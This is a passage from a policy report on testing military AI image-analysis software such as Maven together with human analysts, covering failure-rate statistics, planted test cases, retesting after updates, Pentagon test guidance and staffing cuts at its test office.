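| Images | Number | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 900 | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| Snow | 100 | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

On average, analysts working with the software do better than either analysts or the software alone. In snow, however, analysts do 20 percentage points worse with the software than without it. An army about to fight in winter should switch the software off, or at least hide its labels until the analysts have recorded their own.

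### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose a team completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that. When a test produces no failures, a good approximation is:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of trials

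Rarer failures need many more trials, and even one failure raises the number considerably:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A 1% failure rate would be very high for a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day, as the United States did at the start of the Iran war, because it would mean about ten wrong strikes. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% is more useful and still practical, since the 3,000 trials needed would take 500 hours at ten minutes each, or just over a week for ten reviewers.

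A trial counts towards the total only if the failure could have happened in it. To measure how often reviewers accept wrong labels, testers therefore need 300 images that the software has labelled wrongly. If the software mislabels 5% of images, they would have to go through about 6,000 ordinary images to collect that many.

The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve when each person does many of them. Suppose ten reviewers judge 30 cases each. Failures may cluster among the careless reviewers. If the correlation between results from the same reviewer is only 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. Using more reviewers with fewer cases each would help, as would choosing images from many sites.

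### Monitoring performance in use

No test covers every situation, so an agency also has to keep measuring after analysts start using the software. One method is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

An intelligence agency could plant ten wrong labels a day in its analysts' queue. If the analysts caught 240 of the 300 planted in a month, their estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. An analyst who had seen only 15 of them and caught 12 would also score 80%, but with a margin of error of about 20 points. The method can therefore measure a whole team's performance fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to measure one person's.

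To find out what the software fails to flag, the agency has to insert fake launchers into the raw images and count how many reach the final report, since planting wrong labels does not test for this. It also needs a reliable way to remove planted cases before anyone can act on them, because a fake launcher left in a shared database could end up on a target list.

Acceptance rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If reviewers accept 99% of the software's reports, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking. An independent audit can help tell these apart. If it finds that 10% of the reports are false, then the reviewers are accepting at least nine of every ten false reports.

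Review times can reveal the same problem. Agencies should watch for sudden changes and compare times for similar cases, since buildings take longer to review than obvious tanks. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a case open for longer, so review times are most useful alongside the results from planted cases.

Each update requires a new test because a small change can have a large effect, for better or worse. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the Department of War.

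An update that makes the software more accurate can still make the team worse. If analysts have learned that the old version mistakes lorries for launchers in long shadows, they know when to check its output. A new version may make fewer mistakes, but make them where the analysts do not expect them and so may not check.

Frequent updates, like the overnight retraining of Maven's algorithms during the war in Ukraine, make it impractical to repeat the full test. An agency could run each new version on a fixed set of images within minutes, then give a few analysts a short test on the cases where the old and new versions disagree. DoD requires testing to keep pace with changes to the AI model and continue while forces use the system. Under its manual, the independent test set should also grow over time, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to a few familiar cases.

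### Who does the testing now

NGA's accreditation programme for computer vision models is the most directly relevant to surveillance. The agency is also setting up training for developers and users on assessing the risks of AI. NGA lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the goals that Maven has helped with, but gives no scores to show how close it has come. Accreditation applies to the model, so it does not measure how well analysts work with the model.

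The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, says that testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust is critical to avoiding costly rework. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing, which covers trials under realistic conditions, requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team. But its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that the department's measures of such teamwork "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

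The manual also leaves out generative AI until test procedures improve, so it does not cover chatbots such as Claude, which was part of Maven during the Iran war.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether the services test weapons properly and whether the weapons work, and it publishes more than NGA does. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and rated only four of them fully effective. These figures cover all kinds of weapons and equipment, and the report has no chapter on Maven.

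The report recommends studying operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, often through surveys. These can reveal a badly designed screen. But the nurses' results suggest that surveys are a poor way to find out whether people notice the machine's mistakes, because someone who does not recognise a wrong prediction cannot report having accepted it.

#### Cuts at the test office

The office has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and drop functions that the law did not require. The order projected savings of $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126.

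The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even so, the number of listed programmes per civilian position rose from about three to nearly four, based on GAO's staffing figures for May 2025 and January 2026.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a case of this happening. Military Times reports that the office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and that as of February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes using a fast-track route to the field. Software that changes every few weeks probably needs more of this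 oversight, particularly when its developers are in a hurry.

#### Proposals for certification

ARI wants Congress to require suppliers to certify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a model card listing gaps in its training data, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. Such a card could have warned Maven's users about snow before the invasion of Ukraine.

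ARI argues that weaknesses such as brittleness are design problems that operators cannot fix, and that the conditions for good oversight are hard to change once forces have fielded a system. This is a strong argument for early testing. But certification before a contract would quickly go out of date if the supplier kept updating the model, so the Pentagon would need to renew it after significant changes.

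A model card would be more useful if it also gave the results of a joint test, including how often reviewers caught the system's mistakes in each condition. NGA and DOT&E have not published this figure for Maven. A supplier could not easily produce it alone, because the test would need military analysts and the records they use.
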